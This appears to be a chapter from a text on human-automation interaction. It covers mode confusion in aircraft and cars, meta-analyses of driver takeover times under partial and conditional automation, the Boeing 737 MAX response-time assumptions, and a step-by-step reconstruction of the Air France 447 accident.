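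Johnson and Pritchett then tried the error on 12 airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They told the pilots the study was about landing in poor visibility with a head-up display, a glass panel that shows flight data in front of the window. On the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as co-pilot set a descent of 3,200 feet a minute instead of 3.2 degrees. One pilot noticed immediately and another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Four hit the ground, and six took over only about 500 feet above it, after losing about 2,800 feet, which would have been too late at Strasbourg.

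All 12 pilots noticed that something was odd. Some asked for airbrakes or a shallower angle, which treated the symptoms, but only one worked out that the mode was wrong. This shows how hard the error is to diagnose, even for a pilot who is worried about the descent. None of them had flown an A320, and the experimenter made the error for them, so the study doesn't measure how often pilots select the wrong mode.

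### The state-diagram test

Designers can search for such traps before anybody flies the aircraft. Degani and Kirlik (1995), in *Modes in human-automation interaction*, used a field study of people such as pilots, controllers and technicians to develop hypotheses about why operators move between modes. Asaf Degani later worked with Michael Heymann on a formal check that compares the machine with the user's idea of it:

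1. Draw the machine as a state diagram, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each event that moves it to another. Include events that nobody commands, such as reaching a preset altitude.
2. Draw the user's mental model in the same way, from training material or interviews.
3. Start both diagrams in matching states and feed them the same events.
4. Look for any sequence of events that leaves the user's diagram in a different mode from the machine's.

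Let m be the machine's state and u the mode the user believes it is in. An event e moves them to δ(m, e) and μ(u, e), where δ and μ are the arrows in the two diagrams. If g(m) is the correct name for the machine's mode, the design fails whenever some sequence of events produces g(m) ≠ u. A computer can test for this even though there are endless sequences, because it only needs to check each pair (m, u) that the events can reach. A machine with 20 states and a user's model with five can form at most 100 pairs.

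This is the test applied to the version of the Air Inter accident in which the captain pressed the wrong button:

| Event | Machine | Captain's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Vertical speed |
| Press the button near the knob | Vertical speed, with altitude in metres | Flight path angle |
| Turn the knob 33 clicks | Vertical speed, target 3,300 feet a minute | Flight path angle, target 3.3° |
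| Pull the knob | Descent at 3,300 feet a minute | Descent at 3.3° |

The diagrams diverge at the first press, before the aircraft has done anything unusual. A designer who saw this could move the button, change its shape or make the two targets look different.

OPEN DESCENT is a worse case because mode confusion can occur without anyone pressing the wrong button. A pilot whose mental model lacks the 200-foot rule expects choosing a lower altitude to have one result, when it can have two. That pilot will eventually be wrong about the mode.

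The test depends on an accurate diagram of the user's model. Three of Sarter and Woods' pilots left out the autothrottle and then remembered it when asked, so an interview might have produced a correct diagram that included knowledge they hadn't used. The test would also miss the error of the captain who dialled 33 in a mode he knew was active, because his diagram and the machine's agree throughout. The test can show that a confusion is possible, but not how often it will happen.

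### Three other accidents

The NTSB has investigated accidents in which the two diagrams came apart in other ways.

On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver changed mode without anyone pressing anything. In June 1995, about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and doesn't correct for wind or current. It gave a brief series of beeps and displayed "DR" in small letters. The autopilot steered by the estimated position for more than 30 hours, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt. Leaving the autopilot to follow the planned track was right only while the receiver had satellite data. The officers could have found the error by comparing the GPS with the ship's separate radio navigation receiver,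 so the NTSB blamed overreliance on automation as well as poor design and training. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, the flight control law also changed automatically.

In July 2013, the pilot of Asiana Airlines flight 214 was approaching San Francisco too high in a Boeing 777 when he selected a mode that made the autopilot begin to climb towards a preset altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This also put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and no longer controls airspeed, but he believed it would still keep the aircraft from slowing too much. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103, and the aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the approach and monitored the airspeed poorly, and that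 complicated automation with inadequate documentation and training had contributed to the accident.

A US border-patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after a transfer of control between consoles changed what a lever did. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for flying the Predator B and one for its camera. When the flying console locked up, the pilot transferred control to the other. A lever that had adjusted the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel supply, and its position corresponded to fuel off, so the engine stopped. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before the transfer, and the NTSB named his failure to follow it as part of the probable cause.

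### Drivers who misjudge what is active

Similar problems occur in cars. Lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, are separate functions, and one can stop while the other continues. Mica Endsley, whose work on situation awareness was discussed earlier, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and published a diary study in 2017 that recorded mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. The study covered only her own driving, and she was an expert.

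Crash data suggest that the problem goes beyond one driver. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. In 111 of the 467 crashes it had categorized, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the automatic steering. A firm turn of the wheel could do this while the cruise control continued to hold the speed, so the car might feel as if the automation were still on. But these figures don't show what each driver believed, and calculating the crash risk would also require the number of similar disengagements that ended safely.

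Other drivers know that the system is on but overestimate what it can do. In a 2022 survey of regular users by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although all three systems are only partial automation. Someone who treats a Level 2 car as Level 3 has the wrong mental model of the system, and a better indication of whether it is on will not correct that.

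### Do the usual remedies work?

Clearer displays help less than one might expect. In Johnson and Pritchett's simulator, the mode appeared at the top of the main flight display, and the head-up display showed the aircraft's path and vertical speed, but 11 of the 12 pilots still didn't identify the mode. The French commission calculated that pilots could read a mode change on the A320's main display only if it was within about two degrees of where they were looking, and that a pilot who wasn't expecting the change could miss the box that appeared around a new mode for ten seconds. Evidence from cars is similar. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that, among other changes, made the visual alerts more prominent. By April 2024, NHTSA had opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars.

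Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because a pilot's eyes are often busy. The Royal Majesty's receiver beeped only briefly. A signal that lasted until an officer acknowledged it would have been harder to miss, although having many such signals on a bridge or in a cockpit would create other problems.

Training has a mixed record. In an IIHS experiment reported in 2019, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with partial automation, and half of them first received a short explanation of the dashboard icons. Most of those who received no explanation struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. The explanation helped, but even the people who received it often couldn't say why the function had stopped, so they would have had trouble predicting when it would stop again. Johnson and Pritchett found no relation between total flying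 hours and how soon pilots reacted, though they tested only 12 pilots, too few to rule one out, and none had flown the aircraft before. Sarter and Woods found that pilots with more experience of the automation chose better among its modes. In their view, training is difficult because it has to prepare pilots for combinations of events that any one of them may rarely meet.

Removing modes is the most logical remedy, because a mode that doesn't exist can't be confused with another. But different situations call for different functions, and customers want them. A car could cancel cruise control whenever the driver overrides the steering, so that the loss of speed would make the mode change obvious, but it would then also slow down unexpectedly in traffic. Requiring the user to approve every mode change would address silent changes, but Sarter and Woods point out that this restores much of the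 work the automation was meant to remove. Users of coding agents can also confuse permission modes, and may expect a prompt that the current mode doesn't provide.

Trials with expert crews can miss a confusing mode. Before regulators certified the A320, test crews flew 50 real flights and 20 simulated ones. Observers recorded 97 errors and attributed none to confusing features of the mode controls. Yet the commission that investigated the Strasbourg crash later found that pilots in training often made the kind of error it suspected in that crash.

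## The time and quality of takeovers

Drivers who are mistaken about the mode may not know that they need to take over. A Level 3 car is supposed to alert them with a takeover request, and its designers have to decide how early it should do so. The right timing depends on how soon drivers act and how well they drive afterwards. Researchers have measured how soon drivers act much more often than how well they then drive, mostly in simulators.

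### How a takeover experiment works

The simulator study in *Highly automated driving* follows a typical design. Participants first practised by driving manually for eight minutes and then switching the automation on and off twice on a motorway. In the main drive, the simulated car controlled its own speed and lane position while participants could read a text on a side screen. When the car met a situation it couldn't manage, it showed an alert on that screen and gave an audio prompt. The driver then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button on the wheel.

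Two experiments can report different takeover times for identical behaviour because researchers measure takeover time in different ways. They have to choose a threshold for the driver's first action, since a driver can brush the wheel without deciding to steer. The most common threshold is a two-degree turn of the wheel or 10% of the brake pedal's travel, but *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists ten, ranging from a quarter of a degree of steering to ten degrees. In 30 of the 71 papers it reviewed, researchers timed how long drivers took to switch the automation off, which a driver can do with a button before understanding anything about the road.

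Measures of quality describe the driving that follows. Researchers often use the variation in the car's position within its lane, or the shortest time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed

A car travelling at 25 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle 50 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. The shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre shows how close the driver came to a crash. It is a poor measure on its own, because a driver can keep it high by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind.

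### What makes people faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 mean takeover times for different groups and conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the experiments placed such different demands on participants. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. One of the fastest groups, with a mean of 0.87 seconds, only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

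To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and then fitted a model that used both kinds of information. The baseline case in the model is an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request. The driver is doing a visual task but has nothing in their hands, and no other road users affect the decision. This is what the model predicts when one feature changes:

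| Change from the baseline | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The model uses the logarithm of the takeover time, so each feature multiplies the time instead of adding to it. Holding a device multiplies it by 1.26, and having to consider other road users multiplies it by 1.20. A driver with a phone in hand and traffic alongside would take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds on average.

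Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time. Within single experiments, people with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer to act. Many drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, and some see no reason to hurry, so the delay doesn't mean that more warning makes them less capable. Takeover times measured in relaxed situations therefore reflect drivers' choices as well as their abilities.

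Tasks that occupy a driver's hands delay takeover more than tasks that occupy only the eyes. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds within experiments, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Shi and Bengler (2022) found the same pattern in their own meta-analysis of Level 3 studies, *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*. Having to put something away lengthened takeover time by 0.63 standard deviations, about twice the effect of a visual task. Carmakers could avoid much of this delay by letting drivers read or watch films only on a screen mounted in the car.

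Practice also shortens takeover times, and people responded about a second faster to their second takeover in an experiment than to their first. Many published averages are therefore too low for ordinary drivers, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A participant may have practised a few minutes earlier, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months without a takeover request. Age had no clear effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take over even when they don't strictly need to.

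Sound and vibration alerts each shortened takeover times by about 1.4 seconds compared with purely visual alerts, although five or fewer studies support each figure. A driver who is reading can easily miss a symbol on the dashboard.

A later meta-analysis of 51 studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, summarised by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, supports some of these findings. Alerts shortened takeover times, and each extra second of time budget lengthened them by 1.8%. But Sekadakis and Yannis associated heavier traffic with shorter times and urgent requests with longer ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both. Different definitions may explain the disagreement about traffic, since Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the driver had to consider another road user when choosing what to do, rather than how many cars were on the road. The disagreement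 about urgency is harder to explain, and neither set of percentages is settled.

### Why the mean misleads

A designer has to provide for slow drivers as well as average ones. Conditions that raise the mean takeover time also increase the variation between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation in Zhang and colleagues' data. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, that takeover times are also skewed. The times cannot fall below zero, but some drivers take much longer than average.

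A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve, is a convenient way to describe such data. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The two parameters of the distribution are then:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3)²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 = 0.987

The share of drivers who need more than t seconds is:

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)

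Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. For seven seconds, the value is (1.946 − 0.987) ÷ 0.472 = 2.03, and about 2.1% of drivers lie above it. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would have put the figure at 0.4%. At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 metres every second, so the delays translate into long distances:

| Time since the request | Distance covered at 130 km/h | Drivers who have not yet acted |
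|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 108 m | 41% |
| 5 s | 181 m | 9% |
| 7 s | 253 m | 2% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 0.3% |

Even this is too optimistic if the car is heading for an obstacle. Researchers usually count the time budget up to the moment the car would reach the obstacle, but the driver has to act earlier to avoid hitting it. Stopping from 130 km/h on a dry road takes about 82 metres at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. If the obstacle is 253 metres away, the driver has to start braking fully within 171 metres, or 4.7 seconds. About 11% of the drivers in the example would brake too late, unless they could steer around the obstacle or the car braked for them.

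The example assumes that individual drivers' takeover times follow a lognormal curve. Zhang and colleagues showed only that such a curve fits the average times from different studies, and they warn against using their results to set a generic safe time budget. The curve is especially unreliable at its slow end, because drivers who have fallen asleep don't belong to the same distribution as other drivers.

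Many experimenters have used a budget of seven seconds since Christian Gold and colleagues tested five and seven seconds in 2013. Liang and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of their review, tabulate recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. They call the part of the budget left over after the takeover time the "takeover buffer". One experiment in their table shows how the buffer grows:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Buffer |
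|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers used about one of the first four seconds they gained and almost none of the next eight, which left the rest for steering, braking or correcting a mistake. Across the recommendations in the table, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65, so Liang and colleagues suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. These averages are a weak basis for a rule because some of the recommendations were meant for safety and others for efficiency. In a study outside the table, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

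Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to improve as the time budget rises above the takeover time, but to get worse if the budget is unnecessarily long, because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long the individual driver will need at that moment and adds a buffer. This could work well before a motorway exit, which the car knows about minutes in advance, but it can't give drivers more warning of an obstacle that the sensors have only just detected.

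### Fast responses and poor takeovers

NRSO reports that Sekadakis and Yannis found shorter takeover times associated with harder acceleration and braking, more sideways movement in the lane and a moderate increase in crash rates. The fast responses may not cause the crashes, since an emergency both prompts a fast response and makes a crash more likely. Either way, a carmaker can't show that a handover is safe just by showing that drivers respond quickly.

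Drivers take much longer to regain steady steering than to put their hands back on the wheel. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to hold the car steady in its lane after the automation switched off, which is longer than any of the recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. A driver might drift only slightly in that time, but this matters much more between two lorries than on an empty road, so some designers prefer steering support that continues through the handover.

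The driver also has to realise that a takeover is necessary. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers would do so without a takeover request, as might happen at Level 2. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed the drivers' responses step by step. Seventy-six people supervised a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers had told participants that the system's limits included objects in the lane and that drivers could steer or brake at any time.

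The car in front then swerved out of the lane, exposing a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo gave no warning and did not brake. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it. They could have seen it earlier, when it came into view over a crest 11 seconds away, before the car in front hid it again.

Thirty of the participants had to keep their hands on the wheel, with reminders if they let go. They crashed about as often as the others and responded no sooner. Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. They were later than the drivers who didn't crash at every step, from the first look of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they gave that rating after the event,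 which may have influenced it.

Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement requires drivers to understand that they need to act, which eyes on the road and hands on the wheel can't guarantee. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. A camera that tracks gaze might therefore help to identify a driver at risk before a conflict, even though looking at the object once it appeared did not prevent these drivers from crashing.

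Manual drivers often avoid a conflict before it becomes urgent. In a simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most manual drivers acted in anticipation of hazards. Drivers using hands-off Level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a potential collision. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car will handle a hazard loses time that a manual driver would have used to slow down.

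### Simulators, tracks and roads

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Researchers usually use simulators because they can't put obstacles in front of drivers on a motorway, and because a simulator lets them repeat the same emergency exactly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites comparisons in which motion-based simulators and real vehicles gave similar results. But people who know they are in no danger may respond more slowly than they would on the road, or may treat the session as a game and wait eagerly for the emergency.

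Published mean takeover times can hide the worst outcomes because they leave out drivers who never respond. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) found that only eight of 36 simulator studies reported crash rates. They also found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and no secondary task. Zhang and colleagues detected no effect of simulator quality after accounting for other differences, so the simplicity of the task may matter more than the equipment.

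Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 takeovers on the road, reported by four manufacturers, with mean times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds and an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the simulator studies. But these were largely test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, and a quick response from someone already holding the wheel is weak evidence of how quickly a Level 3 driver using a laptop would take over. The Swedish track experiment is more troubling because its participants were also in a real car and supposed to watch the road, and more than a quarter of them still crashed.

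Simulator studies are most useful for comparisons, such as between two designs or between drivers with and without a handheld phone. They are weaker evidence of how many seconds drivers need to take over. To decide how much time to allow, a carmaker would need individual takeover times from ordinary owners who have used the system for months and aren't expecting a test, including cases where the driver never responded. Long drives in which the system works reliably may also make drivers less alert than a short simulator session does.

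### The ten-second rule for Level 3 cars

Few people have driven a Level 3 car, so ordinary owners have had too few takeovers for anyone to estimate how often takeovers fail. Mercedes-Benz won approval for its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2021 and later raised its top speed from 60 to 95 km/h. BMW began selling a system limited to 60 km/h in 2024. In December 2025, China approved two models for use on specified roads, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. But the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class.

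UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve Level 3 lane-keeping systems, normally allows the driver at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver hasn't responded by then, the car can begin slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. A severe fault may force it to stop sooner. In the lognormal example, about one driver in 370 would need more than ten seconds. The car can stop without that driver's response, but stopping in a motorway lane has its own dangers.

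The regulation has allowed approval for speeds up to 130 km/h since 2023, and at that speed the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If its sensors first detect a stationary lorry at 250 metres, it will reach the lorry in about seven seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to respond to an imminent collision by itself, in line with Bainbridge's rule for fast failures. Handovers are for situations that leave the driver enough time to take over, such as approaching the end of the road where the system is permitted.

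The Xiaomi SU7 that crashed in Anhui was a Level 2 car, and its driver had no such allowance. In an experiment that measured only takeover time, the driver's one-second response would count as excellent.

Xiaomi's figures allow a rough estimate of whether the driver could still have stopped. The car slowed from 116 to 97 km/h in about three seconds, covering some 89 metres. It decelerated at about 1.8 metres per second squared, less than a quarter of what a car can manage on a dry road. Full braking from 116 km/h takes about 65 metres. A driver who braked fully at the moment of takeover might have stopped just short of the barrier, but the braking had to start within about 1.7 seconds of the warning. Xiaomi gave its timeline in whole seconds, and an error of one second would remove the margin.

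The driver had to recognise a barrier at night, choose between steering and braking, and act almost at once, so this is not a criticism of the driver. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver-assistance systems as autonomous driving, which may correct some owners' expectations but does not give them more time to take over.

### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

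Aircraft designers also have to make assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

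When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it. A US congressional investigation later found that Boeing had assumed a response time of four seconds, in line with federal guidance. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

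In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond when the stabiliser moved. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the test pilots had only one problem to deal with. On the accident flights, the same fault also set off airspeed and altitude warnings and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB concluded that the crews had not responded as Boeing assumed, and recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect on pilots of all the alerts from a failure.

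Assuming a longer response time would have been more realistic, but it would not have solved the whole problem. The Lion Air captain responded to the stabiliser's movement by using the switches on his control column to bring the nose back up more than 20 times, and MCAS pushed it down again after each pause. He never cut power to the stabiliser motor, which would have stopped the cycle. A different crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand.

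## Air France 447

Air France flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. On 1 June 2009, its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic at night, and a pilot took the controls at once. The engines and control surfaces kept working, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, reconstructs those minutes from the flight recorders, which searchers raised from the seabed nearly two years later. Times in the report are in UTC.

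### How the speeds disappeared

An airliner calculates its speed from two pressures. A pitot probe, which is a small forward-facing tube, measures total pressure, meaning the pressure of the surrounding air plus the pressure that the aircraft's own motion adds. Other sensors measure static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air alone. The two together give the Mach number M, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

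total pressure ÷ static pressure = (1 + 0.2M²)³·⁵

The total pressure is about 52% above the static pressure at Mach 0.8, but only 6% above it at Mach 0.3. If ice crystals block the pitot tube, the measured total pressure drops towards the static pressure and the calculated speed falls sharply, although the aircraft has not slowed. In an example from the BEA, an A330 flying at Mach 0.8 displays 97 knots instead of 272 when its measured Mach number falls to 0.3. The displayed altitude is also about 300 feet too low, because the computers use the Mach number to correct it. The ice usually clears within a minute or two.

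The A330 has three pitot probes, so its computers can reject a reading that differs from the other two. On flight 447, ice probably blocked all three probes within a few seconds of each other.

### From the disconnection to the sea

The captain had gone to rest at about 2:02, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying sat on the right and had 807 flying hours on the aircraft type, while the one on the left had 4,479. According to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a summary of its earlier findings, the captain left no clear operational instructions and the copilots had not explicitly divided the tasks between them.

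At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The pilot flying said "I have the controls". A gust had rolled the aircraft to the right, and he moved his sidestick to the left and back, which also raised the nose. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections".

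A control law is the set of rules the A330's computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured speeds disagree too much or drop too suddenly, the computers switch to alternate law, which lacks this protection.

Increasing a wing's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, adds lift up to a limit, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls. To recover, the pilot has to reduce the angle, normally by lowering the nose. The A330 displayed pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, but not angle of attack. In its last recorded moment, flight 447 was descending at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots, so it was travelling downwards at about 45 degrees. Its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon.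 Ignoring wind, the angle of attack was about 61 degrees, but the attitude display would have looked as it does in a steep climb.

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds of taking over, while moving the stick from side to side almost to its limits. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat. By 2:10:49 the pitch was a little above 6 degrees, the roll was under control and the angle of attack was just below 5 degrees. But the aircraft was still climbing and had lost about 50 knots.

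Two seconds later the stall warning, a voice repeating "stall" followed by a sound like a cricket, sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. By about 2:11:06 all three displayed speeds were consistent again, so the original fault was over. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, then began to fall.

At 2:11:37 the copilot on the left took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned five seconds later, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. At 2:12:02 both copilots said they had no valid displays. At about 2:12:17 the pilot flying lowered the nose for a while, but the valid readings of the angle of attack never fell below 35 degrees. The recording ended on impact at 2:14:28.

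A BEA simulation suggests that the crew at first needed to level the wings but not to climb or descend. If the pilot flying had made no inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, but its pitch and altitude would have changed only slightly. The simulation covers only the first 49 seconds after the disconnection, because the aircraft then left the range of conditions that test flights had explored.

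### Which stages failed

As in the Anhui crash, a fast first response did not lead to a safe takeover. The recorders provide strong evidence of what the pilots said and did at each stage, but much weaker evidence of what they thought.

| Stage | What the recorders show | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The pilots noticed the disconnection at once and the loss of speeds within 11 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. | Whether they heard the warning |
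| Understand | Neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed or identified the stall. | What they believed was happening |
| Decide | The copilot on the left asked for a descent. | Why the pilot flying climbed, and whether he meant to |
| Act | The pilot flying made mostly nose-up inputs, including after the stall warning. | Whether he knew how far he was pulling |
| Stabilise | He regained some control by 2:10:49 and lost it within seconds. | Whether he thought he had recovered |

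The pilot may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots learn to regard overspeed as a serious danger, and around the time the stall warning began, an arrow on the speed display probably indicated that the aircraft was accelerating, a side effect of the probes thawing. The vibration that followed could also have suggested excessive speed to a pilot who didn't know that high-speed buffet does not occur on this kind of Airbus. But a pilot who feared overspeed would hardly have applied full thrust, as he did at 2:10:51. The thrust levers were at idle by 2:12:02, which fits a fear of overspeed better.

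The false altitude reading may also explain why the pilot first pulled up, but not why the aircraft climbed at 7,000 feet a minute. A pilot who saw the aircraft 300 feet below its assigned level might pull up to correct it, but that would take only a gentle climb.

### A warning that stopped in the stall

In alternate law, the stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on the Mach number. At Mach 0.8 the threshold is about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle, so a gust or a moderate pull on the stick can trigger the warning. It sounded twice just after the autopilot disconnected, for less than a second each time. The BEA calculated that the second warning should have lasted about two seconds longer and that another should have followed. The iced probes probably prevented this by making the measured Mach number too low, which raised the threshold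 to about 10 degrees. The crew therefore heard two short bursts of a valid warning just as their instruments became unreliable, which gave them some reason to think it was false.

Later, as the captain entered the cockpit, the warning stopped for a different reason. The angle of attack was then above 40 degrees. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so the computers ignored them when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This prevents false warnings, but flight 447 was falling at such a steep angle to the air that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots.

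When the pilot flying lowered the nose at about 2:12:17, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the stall warning returned. Anyone judging by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. But the warning returned ten times, and the BEA linked two of these returns to nose-up inputs, so the correct action, lowering the nose, was not the only one that brought the warning back. The recorders also do not show that the pilot reacted to the sound. He had already pulled the nose up through most of the 54 seconds in which the warning worked properly.

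The flight director may also have misled him. It displays two crossbars that show the pilot how to pitch and roll to follow a selected path. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch it off, but this crew left it on, and the bars disappeared and reappeared several times. By 2:10:26 the flight director had changed to vertical speed mode, the mode involved in the Strasbourg crash, although neither pilot had selected it. The BEA recalculated its targets:

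- From 2:10:26 to 2:10:36, the target was a climb at 6,000 feet a minute.
- From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, it was a climb at 1,400 feet a minute.

The longer period covers almost all of the 54-second stall warning. As the aircraft stopped climbing and began to fall, a pilot would have had to pull up to follow the bars. But the bars can't explain the first steep climb, because the nose was already high before a target of 6,000 feet a minute appeared. Whether the pilot followed them later can only be inferred, because the recorders don't show where he was looking.

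### Crews who kept control

Other crews had faced the same failure. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s from five airlines lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. In one case, the displayed speed was continuously invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on flight 447. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

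These crews succeeded without following the procedure. The BEA found no sign that any of them had carried out the actions pilots were supposed to know by heart, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The pilots flying generally concentrated on the flight path, and either held a normal cruising attitude or descended. In a wider set of 17 crew accounts, pilots described the situation as hard to analyse, and many had considered the stall warning inconsistent with what they saw.

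On this record, such handovers do not usually end in loss of control. If one in five did, 13 safe outcomes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. Airbus knew of 16 similar incidents between February 2005 and March 2009. Adding flight 447 gives one loss of control in 17, or about 6%. This is a rough estimate, because crews may not have reported every incident and one accident is too few to establish a rate. Even a much lower rate would be alarming for a failure that could kill everyone on board.

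In the same cases, crews nearly always failed to diagnose the fault and apply the prescribed remedy, but the aircraft usually stayed safe because its thrust and pitch were already about right. A takeover can therefore succeed without much understanding if the person does little and the fault soon clears.

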